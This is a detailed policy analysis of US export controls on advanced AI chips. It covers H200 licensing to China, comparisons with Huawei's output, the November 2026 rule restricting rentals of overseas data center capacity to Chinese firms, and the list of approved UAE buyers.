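- Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. He did not explain how the government had reached that number.
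- SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, estimated Huawei's 2025 output at about 800,000. Its analysts worked from the supply chain, counting the dies Huawei had stockpiled from TSMC, the capacity of the Chinese foundry SMIC, and the available high-bandwidth memory.
- Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2026. This was a production target from people familiar with the company's plans, so it does not show what Huawei achieved.

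The sources may disagree partly because they count different things. A 910C contains two large dies, so a count of dies can be twice as high as a count of finished chips. Stockpiled TSMC dies can also raise output for a year or two, whether or not Chinese factories can make replacements. SemiAnalysis expected memory to become the main limit once Huawei used up its stock of foreign HBM, which the United States blocked China from buying starting in December 2024.

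Even with this uncertainty, the American licenses were large relative to Chinese production. If all 879,868 licensed chips were H200s, BIS approved chips with a combined TPP of about 13.9 billion in six months. That is nearly twice the roughly 7.5 billion that Huawei hoped to produce in a year by making 600,000 Ascend 910Cs, its main chip. It is also almost 18 times the three-year cap that the AI Diffusion Rule would have set for a country such as India.

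The chips that reached the mainland made much less difference. If Chinese internet companies received 50,000 H200s, the chips' combined TPP would be 790 million, about a tenth of the TPP of Huawei's planned output.

Researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, used public information to compile data on about 500 AI supercomputers. In March 2025, the United States had about 75% of their combined performance and China about 15%. The researchers estimated that their data covered only 10% to 20% of the world's capacity. Chinese companies have reasons to hide their largest clusters, so China's true share could be higher.

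Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations multiplied estimates of Huawei's and Nvidia's output by the performance of their current and planned chips. He concluded that Huawei would produce about 5% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The method favors Nvidia by leaving out other Chinese manufacturers, such as Cambricon, but it also leaves out the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, which would widen the American lead. The falling percentages depend on Nvidia's chips continuing to improve much faster than Huawei's, and on Huawei not getting better manufacturing equipment.

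Both comparisons predate most of 2026, so they are weak evidence of the gap today. A more recent sign is the price of an eight-chip H200 server, which was more than 6 million yuan, or about $900,000, on the mainland's unofficial market in October 2026, roughly three times the price a year earlier. Chinese customers had also ordered more than six million Nvidia RTX PRO 5500s, but Nvidia might make only three million for the whole world in 2027, according to a Reuters report in BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). Those orders probably overstate demand, because customers who expect a shortage often order more than they need. The server price is better evidence, because buyers have no such reason to pay triple.

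Chinese AI developers also describe a shortage. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the chip embargo, not money. In January 2026, Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of the team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote huge amounts to research. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Huawei's chips, run into persistent technical problems, and gone back to Nvidia's for training.

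These accounts suggest that the controls slow research and make training less reliable, but they do not show by how much. A laboratory that falls behind has an incentive to blame its chips. The shortage has pushed Chinese companies to use computing power more efficiently, and they can rent chips abroad. DeepSeek's V3, trained on weakened H800s, came close to the best American models of the time.

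### Dependence against scarcity

Supporters argue that the sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology, because developers who write software for Nvidia's chips have to rewrite some of it to switch to Huawei's. They also argue that Nvidia can use the revenue to develop better products. When BIS released the January rule, Kessler said that export controls should change as technology does and that controlled sales of the H200 would strengthen the American technology ecosystem, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has said that the restrictions reduced the company's share of China's data center market from a near monopoly to effectively nothing.

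Opponents reply that Chinese AI companies lack computing power more than anything else, so selling it to them helps them catch up. Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said at a January hearing that China would probably overtake the United States in AI if it could buy Nvidia's chips freely. Expert witnesses there doubted that China was about to take the lead but warned that more American chips could speed up its AI and military programs, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026). In April, after a classified briefing, Mast and the chairman of the House Intelligence Committee said in *Chairmen Crawford, Mast Statement on Joint Briefing on Tech Competition with China* (2026) that the controls had strengthened the American advantage, but they published no figures to support this.

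The evidence supports part of the dependence argument. Chinese companies still want Nvidia's chips, even though they can buy domestic ones, and DeepSeek's return to Nvidia shows that switching is difficult. But the argument also depends on Chinese companies being free to choose their chips, and Beijing limits that choice. It has let them import a limited number of H200s for training, where Chinese chips are weakest, while reserving state-funded data centers and as much inference as possible for domestic manufacturers. Under that policy, American companies supply what Huawei can't yet, and Huawei keeps the customers it needs to improve.

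American policy has also made it less attractive for Chinese companies to depend on Nvidia's chips. The United States allowed the H20, blocked it, allowed it again for a payment, and then allowed the much faster H200. A Chinese company that built its business on these chips would have to expect another reversal. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) says that licensing the H200 while Congress considered restricting remote access to similar chips sent mixed signals about Washington's aims.

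The scarcity argument has better support in the short term. Chinese buyers pay several times the official price for an H200, and the H200s that BIS licensed have more total computing power than Huawei's planned annual output of its main chip. But if H200s helped China as much as opponents of the sales think, the Chinese government should have let them all in. Its refusal suggests that it, like supporters of the sales, considers dependence on American chips a real disadvantage for China, and that it will accept slower AI development for a few years to avoid that dependence.

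So far, Beijing's limits have prevented most of the harm that opponents of the sales feared and most of the influence that supporters hoped for. Beijing could change that quickly. If there really are 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, letting them into the mainland would add about 9.5 billion TPP, more than Huawei planned to produce with the 910C in 2026. Nvidia's decision to stop shipping would not affect those chips.

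## Renting computing power from data centers abroad

A company that cannot buy an AI chip may still be able to use one over a network. Until November 19, 2026, a Chinese company that needed a license to buy B300s for a data center in Malaysia could rent the same chips from a Malaysian owner, usually without anyone asking BIS for permission. *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026) cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington research institute, that rentals abroad make up 23% of China's computing power in 2026. About two-thirds of the rented capacity is in Southeast Asia, which would be roughly 15% of China's total.

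### Why renting was legal

In January 2009, BIS said in an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through grid or cloud computing is not subject to the EAR. It reaffirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The EAR controls shipments and transfers of items, and a customer who runs a program on someone else's server never receives the chip. BIS similarly did not treat it as an export when an American company let foreigners use a program on its server, as long as they could not download it and received no code, license key or controlled technology.

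The opinions mattered less in 2009, when few people rented computing power to train AI models. By November 2025, Alibaba and ByteDance were training models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centers, according to a Financial Times report cited in *美, 중국의 해외 AI 반도체 사용 막는다…동남아 AIDC '대출 리스크' 부상* (황, 2026). BIS had narrowed its position slightly in May 2025. It warned sellers that they might need a license if they knew that a cloud company would use the chips to train a model for a Chinese customer, and that the model would be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Training models for ordinary commercial use remained legal.

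Congress has considered a broader fix, the Remote Access Security Act, which would add remote access to the activities the government can control under the Export Control Reform Act. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, but it was not law in early December, when *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) listed it among the legislation still to come. Press reports name three bills as sources for the export controls in the annual defense bill, and the Remote Access Security Act is not one of them.

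BIS acted first, under its existing powers. Its November 2026 rule added section 744.24 to the EAR. This section controls the chips in a data center according to who will rent them.

### What section 744.24 covers

A seller needs a license for advanced computing items if it knows they will go into a data center that provides more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP (the sum of the chips' individual TPPs) to companies that are headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau or have an ultimate parent there. The license requirement applies to the shipment or transfer of the chips, so renting out computing power is still not an export in itself. Wiley concludes in its alert that the rule "materially narrows" the old position without entirely overturning it. In practice, the rule may still limit rentals, because data center operators cannot rent out chips that sellers won't ship to them.

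The data center can be anywhere outside the United States. In *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, Johnson (2026) wrongly describes the rule as restricting sales to data centers "in arms-embargoed nations". The customer or its parent must be headquartered in such a country or Macau, but BIS applies the control to data centers "wherever located", so a data center in Finland falls under it if it rents enough chips to Alibaba. Reports from before the rule can also mislead. In mid-November, 황 relayed a list of seven countries that the new controls would cover, including Norway and South Africa. Neither is among the five countries that BIS added to the location test, but the data center control applies in both.

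The control does not apply to data centers in the United States, or to other domestic deliveries. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can still legally build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad. A Chinese laboratory may therefore be able to use 2,000 B300s in Texas without the license that the same arrangement would require in Malaysia. One reason to treat the Texas data center differently is that American officials can inspect it and subpoena its records, though the laboratory could train the same model in either place.

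The control also applies to chips that a data center already has. Suppose the Malaysian company buys its 2,000 B300s to serve a local bank, and a year later Alibaba replaces the bank as the customer. That change of end use is an in-country transfer, so the owner or operator must get a license before making it. According to Morrison Foerster, the requirement applies even if whoever holds the chips had no part in the original sale, so a company that buys used servers has the same duty.

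The de minimis allowance does not protect a reexporter that knows about a prohibited use, so a server maker with that knowledge cannot avoid the control by combining American chips with enough foreign equipment.

BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or videos that an online store or social network shows each user. It says these do not pose the same national security threat. The exemption could help ByteDance, whose TikTok depends on recommendations, but it covers only this control. A ByteDance subsidiary that wants to buy chips for the same purpose still needs a license under the headquarters test.

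The exception will be hard to check because a company can use the same accelerators to rank videos one week and train a language model the next. An operator that rents out whole servers may not see what its customer runs on them. The operator could ask for a written promise, but checking it would require monitoring the customer's work, which many customers would refuse to allow.

### The threshold in chips

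The threshold in chips is 12,000,000 divided by the TPP of one chip. For the H100, that is 12,000,000 ÷ 15,824, or about 758. The table gives the largest whole number of each chip that stays within the limit.

| Chip | TPP | Most chips within the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,824 | 758 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 333 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 222 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 140,000 | 85 |
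| AMD MI455X | 160,000 | 75 |

The Malaysian company could rent 222 of its 2,000 B300s, or about 11%, to Chinese customers without reaching the threshold. It could rent them only one rack of Rubin chips, which Nvidia sells in racks of 72. If BIS accepted the faster 4-bit rate that Nvidia advertises for Rubin, even one rack would exceed the threshold. Only the part of a data center that serves Chinese companies counts toward the threshold. Garcia Herrero describes it as low enough to cover almost any AI data center, which is true when the whole data center is counted.

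The threshold still allows a fair amount of AI training. DeepSeek used about 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3 on H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s. The same training would take about five months on 758 such chips, compared with about two months on the 2,048 that DeepSeek used. TPP measures speed, so the length of a rental doesn't affect the calculation. On a literal reading, the limit is 222 B300s whether they are rented for a weekend or for three years.

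BIS adds together the capacity of "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If an operator rents a Chinese company 100 B300s in each of five linked buildings, the total is 27,000,000 TPP and the control applies. If the buildings are not linked, each provides 5,400,000 TPP and none exceeds the limit.

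BIS is less clear about how to count several customers, referring in one passage to computing power for "an entity" and in another to computing power for "companies". Ten unrelated Chinese start-ups renting 50 B300s each would be under the limit if BIS counted them separately, but together they would have 27,000,000 TPP. A cautious operator would add them up. Capacity is also hard to count on shared systems, because a customer that uses only 100 chips at a time may have access to a pool of thousands. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing power they provide to Chinese customers from the rest. It considers the threshold and the method of adding up capacity key subjects for public comments.

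### When the rule applies

The rule is already in force, and the 90 days apply only to services that existed before BIS published it. Press reports have confused these dates. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026), for example, says the rule "takes effect in 90 days".

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| November 16, 2026 | The rule goes on public display |
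| November 19, 2026 | The rule is published and takes effect, so new shipments and changes of use can need a license |
| December 21, 2026 | Qualifying shipments that were already on their way must be complete |
| February 17, 2027 | Data centers that already served Chinese companies above the threshold must have a license to continue |

The last two dates come from AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), which summarizes the research firm's analysis. The 30-day allowance for shipments ends on a Saturday, which is probably why the summary gives the following Monday.

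An operator has to obtain the license, not just apply for it, within the 90 days. BIS's 90-day limit for handling an application can pause, so an operator that applied on the first day could reach February 17 without an answer.

BIS says operators that continue without a license will "face future export restrictions", which is an unusual penalty. BIS may have chosen it because its authority over an unchanged service is weak. If an operator bought its chips legally in 2025 and still rents them to the same customer, there is no new shipment or change of use for BIS to license. But BIS can refuse to let the operator get more chips. For a company whose servers will be out of date in a few years, this could be worse than a fine.

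### What an operator must learn about its customers

The "robust due diligence" that BIS requires covers both customers and their owners. An operator should start with the company that signs the contract, find its ultimate parent and where that parent is headquartered, and then find out who owns both companies.

Suppose a Singapore start-up with Chinese shareholders but no parent company wants to rent 300 B300s from the Malaysian operator. Its shareholders alone do not bring it under the control, but the operator should ask why it needs the chips and who will use them. If the start-up plans to rent them to a company in Shenzhen, the operator is providing indirect access, which counts the same as direct access. Customers that resell computing power are therefore the hardest to check, because the operator also needs to know about their customers, whom it has never dealt with.

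The owner of the building may know even less, because it may never have seen its tenant's customer list. In Southeast Asia, 84% of data centers are colocation sites, where a landlord provides space, power and cooling to other companies, according to Garcia Herrero. BIS requires the owner or operator of the data center, or another party making the transfer, to get the license for a change of use. If the landlord, server owner and cloud company are separate, all three will want a contract that says which of them has to apply.

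Banks have also begun pressing their data center clients for details of who uses their chips and for proof that they comply with the US rules, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026). A bank can ask for a customer list before it lends, and many operators will answer a lender more readily than a foreign government.

### The dispute over past deployments

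The rule also contains statements about whether earlier data center deployments serving Chinese companies were legal. Morrison Foerster calls these statements "significant but contestable". An operator that needed a license in 2025 and did not have one may face penalties for that year even if it gets a license by February 2027.

Operators can cite the opinions of 2009 and 2014. Wiley interprets them in its alert to mean that, before this rule, US export controls did not stop data centers from providing remote access to places where shipping the chips would need a license. Operators can also cite BIS's description of the control as "new" and "a logical extension of existing controls", which suggests that the law did not already require a license for remote access. BIS also gave existing services 90 days to get a license, which supports the same reading, although BIS could say it was only being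 lenient, as it was in May 2026 with data centers that had bought chips in good faith.

BIS has a better argument about chips that a data center bought for one Chinese customer. It describes the older headquarters test as covering chips "for entities headquartered in" China and the other countries concerned. If a Chinese company chose the servers, paid for them in advance and had sole use, BIS could argue that the company was the real end user and that the Malaysian owner was only holding the chips for it. The opinions on cloud computing dealt with selling capacity as a service and fit such an arrangement poorly.

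That argument would also affect American companies. If a sole tenant counts as the end user, then chips that a Malaysian company installs for Microsoft alone should qualify for the exemption for American companies in Malaysia. BIS would have trouble denying Microsoft the exemption while treating a Chinese tenant as the end user of the chips in an identical building. The operators' case is strongest for ordinary cloud services with many customers, and weakest where the operator kept only legal ownership of the servers and the Chinese customer controlled everything else.

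### Early effects on cloud contracts

Companies began to adjust before the rule appeared. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that in early November, Nvidia told cloud companies to get at least 51% of their revenue from outside China. At the same time, Chinese cloud companies and AI developers were trying to secure Nvidia capacity abroad while they still could, according to a November 12 Reuters report that 황 cites.

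After November 19, sellers of Nvidia chips went further than the law requires. Two people told CNBC that sellers were refusing to supply cloud companies if any of the capacity would go to Chinese customers (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*). The rule would let the Malaysian company rent 222 B300s to Chinese customers without a license, and more with one, but it can't do either if its supplier forbids any rentals to Chinese customers. The sellers' caution is understandable, since they gain little from a small Chinese tenant and could be liable if it turned out to be a large one.

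Nvidia also told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, and banks put related loans on hold, according to press reports collected by Nanos and colleagues. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies delayed or canceled after the rule. The total does not separate delays from cancellations, and some of the delayed business may resume once operators have licenses. The effect of section 744.24 is also hard to separate from that of the new location requirement, which began the same day and affects even Southeast Asian data centers with no Chinese customers.

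Rental prices provide only limited evidence of the rule's effect. The price of renting a B300 fell 7%, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 on November 24, according to an index that The Business Times cites from Liquid Compute, a start-up building an exchange for computing power. The company's chief executive said that Asian operators were trying to sell excess capacity to American customers. But by the same account, prices had started falling in October, before BIS announced the rule, and the November price was still 58% higher than a year earlier. Operators that can attract American customers should be able to replace much of their lost Chinese business.

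The danger is greater for operators that built for one Chinese customer. DayOne, a Singapore company, earned 69% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 from a single customer, which Reuters believes is ByteDance. In October, it raised about $3.67 billion more to expand in the Malaysian state of Johor, according to 황. Garcia Herrero counts $48 billion of syndicated loans (shared among several banks) to Southeast Asian data centers since 2023, but could identify only $3.6 billion for projects that get more than 80% of their revenue from China. The $3.6 billion figure is probably far too low because little information about tenants is public.

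### Early effects on Chinese laboratories

The rule will probably affect Chinese laboratories more slowly, since data centers that already serve them have until February to comply. The Institute for Progress had expected rentals abroad to grow from 23% of China's computing power in 2026 to 32% in 2027. If licenses are hard to get, China will lose that growth first, then some of its existing rented capacity as contracts end.

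SemiAnalysis expects Chinese companies to train more of their models at home and run them abroad, according to AIAIAI.FYI. This split makes technical sense because training a large model needs many chips working closely together, while a company can answer users' questions from small, separate groups of chips, each under the threshold. The split also fits Beijing's policy of reserving imported H200s for training. However, finding enough chips at home is difficult. Garcia Herrero puts the performance of two leading Chinese chips, Huawei's Ascend 950DT and Cambricon's Siyuan 590, at 55% to 75% below the H100's, and a B300 has more than three times the H100's TPP.

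### The arguments for and against

Supporters say the rule removes an obvious contradiction. The United States refused to sell Chinese companies its best chips but let them use the same chips in Malaysia, where they could train equally capable models. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that China had exploited such loopholes "for years". BIS says the rule brings protections for remote access closer to those for physical shipments.

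Some critics accept that goal but object to the design of the restrictions. Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026), in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, support some restrictions on China but warn that poorly designed ones damage American interests. There is also a security argument for renting, because an operator can cut off a tenant within hours, while nobody can recall an H200 once it is in China. A Chinese company that rents abroad depends on American technology without possessing it, which is close to what supporters of the H200 sales say they want. BIS can still allow such rentals because it reviews applications case by case, so the strength of the objection depends on how many licenses BIS grants.

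The rule has also led China to threaten countermeasures. Garcia Herrero notes that China's trade truce with the United States ends on January 10, 2027, and that China has great leverage through its control of rare earths and other critical minerals. The deadline for existing services comes five weeks after the truce ends, so either government could use it in the negotiations.

The most practical objection is that BIS may be unable to enforce the threshold. Operators can count the chips each customer rents from their server assignments and bills, but it is harder to know who the customers are. Garcia Herrero estimates that 32% of data center capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has links to China, but that the share could be as high as 63% if every unknown tenant were Chinese. BIS can demand records that a private analyst cannot see, but only from companies it can reach,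 and it is short of staff.

A Chinese laboratory could also divide its order, for example by renting 200 B300s from each of ten unrelated operators, none of which would know about the others. Each rental would be under the threshold, but the laboratory would have nine times the threshold in total. It would struggle to train one large model across the ten sites, and if it connected them closely enough to try, BIS might regard them as linked. But it could still run ten separate experiments or serve millions of users. The threshold therefore does more to prevent large training runs than to limit a Chinese company's total computing power.

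BIS could catch more of this by requiring operators to report all their Chinese customers, as data centers in its VEU program must, and comparing the reports. Lowering the threshold to zero would make the rule simpler to check, and sellers already demand a zero threshold from their customers. But it would subject a Chinese student who rents one chip for an afternoon to a licensing system designed for companies training advanced models.

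## The United Arab Emirates and its list of approved buyers

Whether a company in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) needs a license for AI chips depends mostly on whether BIS has named it. Since July 10, 2026, Microsoft and the Abu Dhabi company G42 have been able to order as many B300s as they like for data centers in the UAE without a license. A company that BIS has not named must get one, as the Malaysian company must in Malaysia. Supplement no. 8 to part 740 of the EAR lists the named companies and also covers the UAE's government agencies.

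G42 develops AI systems and builds data centers, and its subsidiary Core42 provides cloud computing. MGX is a state-backed investment firm with stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, a brother of the UAE's president, chairs both G42 and MGX. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), he also chairs the country's sovereign wealth fund. As national security adviser, he is the official Washington would ask to keep chips away from China, and he also runs the companies that most want to buy them.

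### G42's ties to China

The United States began requiring licenses for AI chip sales to the UAE in 2023. In August, Nvidia disclosed that it needed licenses for some sales to the Middle East. In November, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the requirement to most of Country Group D:4, which then included the UAE.

American officials worried mainly about G42's dealings with China. According to a Financial Times report relayed by Middle East Eye, US intelligence agencies learned in 2022 that G42 had given Huawei technology that China used to extend the range of its air-to-air missiles. The report relies on anonymous sources, and the technology it describes included software for optimizing a missile's flight, so it is evidence about G42's choice of partners but only weak evidence about whether G42 would pass on American chips.

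In late 2023, G42 said it would phase out Chinese hardware, and its investment fund then sold its stakes in Chinese companies. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024. According to The Jerusalem Post, the deal included a binding security framework, which the companies developed in consultation with the US and UAE governments, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. Microsoft could now monitor G42 from the inside, but it also had a commercial interest in G42 getting more chips. BIS continued to require licenses. By April 2025, *The UAE's Trump-Era AI Strategy* (Adamson, 2025) was warning the new administration to be wary of the UAE's efforts to court it.

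### The May 2025 agreement

President Trump visited Abu Dhabi in May 2025, days after his administration had said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. The two governments signed an AI cooperation framework and announced a data center campus there with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick promised "strong security guarantees to prevent diversion of US technology", as The National's *Trump AI diplomacy* (2025) reports. The White House said the UAE had committed to "stringent measures" against diversion, according to The Cipher Brief.

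Neither statement gave a number of chips. Trump said only that the two countries would create "a path" for the UAE to buy advanced chips from American companies. The numbers in circulation come mostly from the press:

| Number of chips | What it refers to | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 a year | All UAE purchases under the May 2025 plan | Press reports |
| 100,000 a year | G42's share of that plan | Press reports |
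| Up to 35,000 | Nvidia Blackwell processors licensed for G42 in November 2025 | Commerce Department |
| Unknown | Chips that reached G42 before July 2026 | No published figure |
| No stated limit | G42's purchases since July 10, 2026 | BIS rule |

The 500,000 figure appears in a CNBC report relayed by CryptoRank and in a New York Times report relayed by BeInCrypto. BeInCrypto adds that a fifth of the chips would go to G42. That is 100,000, the number Leber and colleagues say G42 had sought each year. These figures only weakly confirm each other, since they may all come from the same negotiators. The chip model also matters, because 500,000 B300s would have about 3.4 times as much TPP as the same number of H100s, the chip CryptoRank specifies.

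In July 2025, officials were still deciding whether to sell chips directly to a company under Sheikh Tahnoon's control, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Middle East Eye. The Commerce Department reportedly pressed the UAE to fulfill its investment pledges before it would authorize any sales. In November, the department approved the first large license for G42 and one for Humain, Saudi Arabia's AI company, and attached "rigorous security and reporting requirements" to both.

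Some accounts of that decision leave unclear whether the two companies got 35,000 chips each or shared them. Leber and colleagues say the approval was enough to fill a 100-megawatt data center in each country. At 35,000 chips per data center, that is about 2.9 kilowatts per chip, which is plausible for a B300 with its share of the networking and cooling. If the companies split the chips evenly, the figure would be 5.7 kilowatts, which is too high. G42 therefore probably got the full 35,000. If they were B300s, their combined TPP was 1.89 billion, about 2.4 times what the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed the whole country over three years.

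In February 2026 G42 announced a system to show American officials who was using its chips. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, told a House committee that the system would use "cryptographic tracking and end-user verifications" and could serve as a model for other large companies (Combs 2026, *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*). Helberg called the system voluntary, and BIS did not make it a condition of G42's approval five months later.

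### A favored country that still needs licenses

BIS announced the new rule on July 10, 2026. It removed the UAE from Country Groups D:3 and D:4 and added it to A:5, which also includes Japan, Germany and India. Most of the rule's effects are unrelated to AI. The UAE can now receive more military and space goods without a license, and American companies face fewer restrictions on supporting its drone programs.

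For any other country, joining A:5 would also have ended the location-based license requirement for AI chips. BIS kept the requirement for the UAE and made exceptions for approved buyers. For the slower 3A090.b chips, it added the UAE by name to the requirement, alongside the D groups. For 3A090.a chips, which include the B300, it relied on the worldwide requirement left over from the AI Diffusion Rule, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026). BIS was not enforcing that requirement in Japan and Germany but said it would enforce it in the UAE. BIS rewrote the .a requirement in November, so sellers to the UAE should follow the new wording.

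BIS limited a second benefit of A:5 in the same way. License Exception Strategic Trade Authorization (STA) lets sellers ship many sensitive goods to trusted countries without applying for a license. In the UAE, sellers can use it only for buyers that BIS has approved for STA.

BIS classified the rule as "not significant" for White House review. It expected about 50 fewer license applications a year, which would save $950 in paperwork. These figures are a poor measure of the rule's importance, because a single application can cover tens of thousands of chips.

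### Who is on the list

The July text of the supplement, published in the Federal Register, treats buyers as follows:

| Buyer | AI chips without a license? | STA? | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE government agencies, including the Ministry of Defense and Armed Forces | Yes | Yes | None |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None |
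| G42 (including G42 Cloud Technology) and Core42 | Yes | No | April 6, 2027 |
| MGX | No, but BIS intends to review applications favorably | No | Not applicable |
| State-owned corporations, and contractors or grantees of government agencies | Not unless BIS approves them separately | Not unless BIS approves them separately | Not applicable |

The approval of an American company extends to its subsidiaries. G42's entry has no wording that extends its approval in this way, which is probably why BIS listed Core42 separately. Other G42 subsidiaries may therefore not qualify.

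American companies outside the group of eight face a stricter rule in the UAE than in Malaysia, where they need no license if the seller files its reports. CoreWeave, an American cloud company, was not on the July list for the UAE, so it would need either a license or its own approval there. The difference is odd, because BIS has called the risk of diversion in Malaysia unacceptable and has praised the UAE's controls. BIS may have wanted to know which companies were coming to the UAE before it approved them.

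MGX's position is less secure than much of the press coverage suggests. BIS says in one sentence of the rule's introduction that it intends to "favorably review" applications involving the company. MGX is not in the supplement, so a seller still has to apply before shipping chips to it. The statement covers applications "involving" MGX, which could include those for a data center that MGX finances and someone else runs. Latham & Watkins' *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE* also distinguishes this statement from a place on the list.

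### Every user must qualify

A seller can ship without a license only if BIS has approved both the ultimate consignee and all the end users. If Core42 receives 10,000 B300s and transfers 1,000 to a state-owned oil company, the oil company becomes an end user. BIS's approval of government agencies does not cover the company, so the transfer needs a license even though the chips never leave Abu Dhabi.

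The oil company could probably rent the same 1,000 chips from Core42 without a license. BIS has long held that a cloud customer does not receive the hardware, which would leave Core42 as the only end user. The limit on state-owned companies therefore restricts who can hold the chips much more than who can benefit from them. It is less certain that the oil company could rent without a license if it is the only customer for those servers.

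A ministry can receive chips for its own data center, but if it hires a local company to take delivery and run the servers, that company may be the ultimate consignee, an end user or both. The ministry can avoid this uncertainty by hiring Core42 or Microsoft, which are approved, so the rule will probably steer government work toward approved companies, whether or not BIS intended it.

The license requirement does not mention the purchaser. An investor such as MGX could apparently pay for chips that go to Core42 without needing a license, as long as it neither receives nor uses them.

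The exemption also applies only to chips for use in the UAE, so the rule did not change G42's position abroad, although Leber and colleagues write that G42 can now build some of the world's largest data centers "at home and abroad". G42 still needs a license to put B300s in Saudi Arabia and, since November, in Malaysia. It does not need one in France, but that was already true before July.

### The April 2027 deadline

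BIS approved G42 and Core42 for only 270 days, until April 6, 2027. In the rule's introduction, BIS says they must apply again to keep their status if they have not become "U.S. companies" by then. Under the supplement, which is stricter, their approval expires automatically on that date "absent subsequent notice by BIS", with no exception for a company that has become American. G42 should therefore make sure it gets a notice from BIS even if it becomes a U.S. company.

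BIS did not define a US company. Emirati officials have said that G42 plans to become a US company with mostly American owners, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access*. But the chip rules usually depend on where a company has its headquarters, not on who owns it. A mostly American-owned G42 with headquarters in Abu Dhabi might satisfy BIS in April and still count as a foreign company in Malaysia. If it moved its headquarters to the United States, it could also receive chips without a license in Malaysia and the other four countries that BIS added in November.

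Selling a majority of G42 would be a large transaction. In early September, G42 was in exploratory talks with possible investors about raising billions of dollars, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Al Bayan's *«جي 42» تدرس جمع مليارات الدولارات* (2026). To gain a majority by buying only new shares, new investors would have to put in more than the whole company was worth beforehand, so the existing owners will probably have to sell some of their shares, although Microsoft's stake would count toward an American majority.

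American ownership would give the US government more power over G42 but would not necessarily give Americans control. Sheikh Tahnoon could remain chairman, and the shareholder agreement could let him make the main decisions. BIS would have to examine voting rights and board appointments as well as ownership percentages.

The deadline gives BIS some leverage, but it also gives G42 a reason to buy early. BIS set no limit on how many chips G42 can receive before April 6. If the approval lapses, G42 will need licenses for new deliveries but can keep and use the chips it already has. Nvidia's production schedule and G42's supply of finished buildings are the main limits on how many chips G42 could stockpile before the deadline.

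### Approval in 30 days

Other companies can ask to join the list by requesting an advisory opinion from BIS. The Secretary of Commerce consults the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser, and has 30 days to decide. BIS then has five more days to tell the applicant. BIS can approve a company for AI chips, for STA or for both. Latham & Watkins notes that BIS has not specified what a request must contain, and suggests including documents on the applicant's compliance program, corporate structure and planned use of the goods.

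This is faster than an ordinary license application, which took 62 days on average in 2025. The decision is also more important, because a license covers a stated number of chips, while a place on the list covers all future orders for use in the UAE. Yet fewer departments take part, because the rule gives the Departments of Defense and Energy no role in choosing approved buyers.

After a favorable decision, BIS must "initiate the process" of adding the company to the supplement, but the rule sets no deadline for finishing that process. If G42 has to use this route to keep its status, it should apply well before March 2, 2027, which is 35 days before its approval expires.

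### Approved operators with Chinese customers

Approval does not override part 744 of the EAR, which restricts particular users and uses. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Abu Dhabi still needs a license to receive AI chips, as it would anywhere else outside the United States. An approved buyer also cannot transfer chips to a company on the Entity List without a license.

Part 744 has included the rule on rented computing power since November 19, so an approved UAE operator needs a license to provide more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to Chinese companies. If G42 installed 35,000 B300s, it could rent only 222 of them, or 0.6%, to Chinese customers without a license.

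Leber and colleagues warned in July that the UAE rule would remove limits on Chinese companies' remote access to data centers there, because BIS had imposed those limits as license conditions. The gap was serious at the time because the main protection left was BIS's guidance of May 2025, which did not cover ordinary commercial use. The November rule closed most of the gap.

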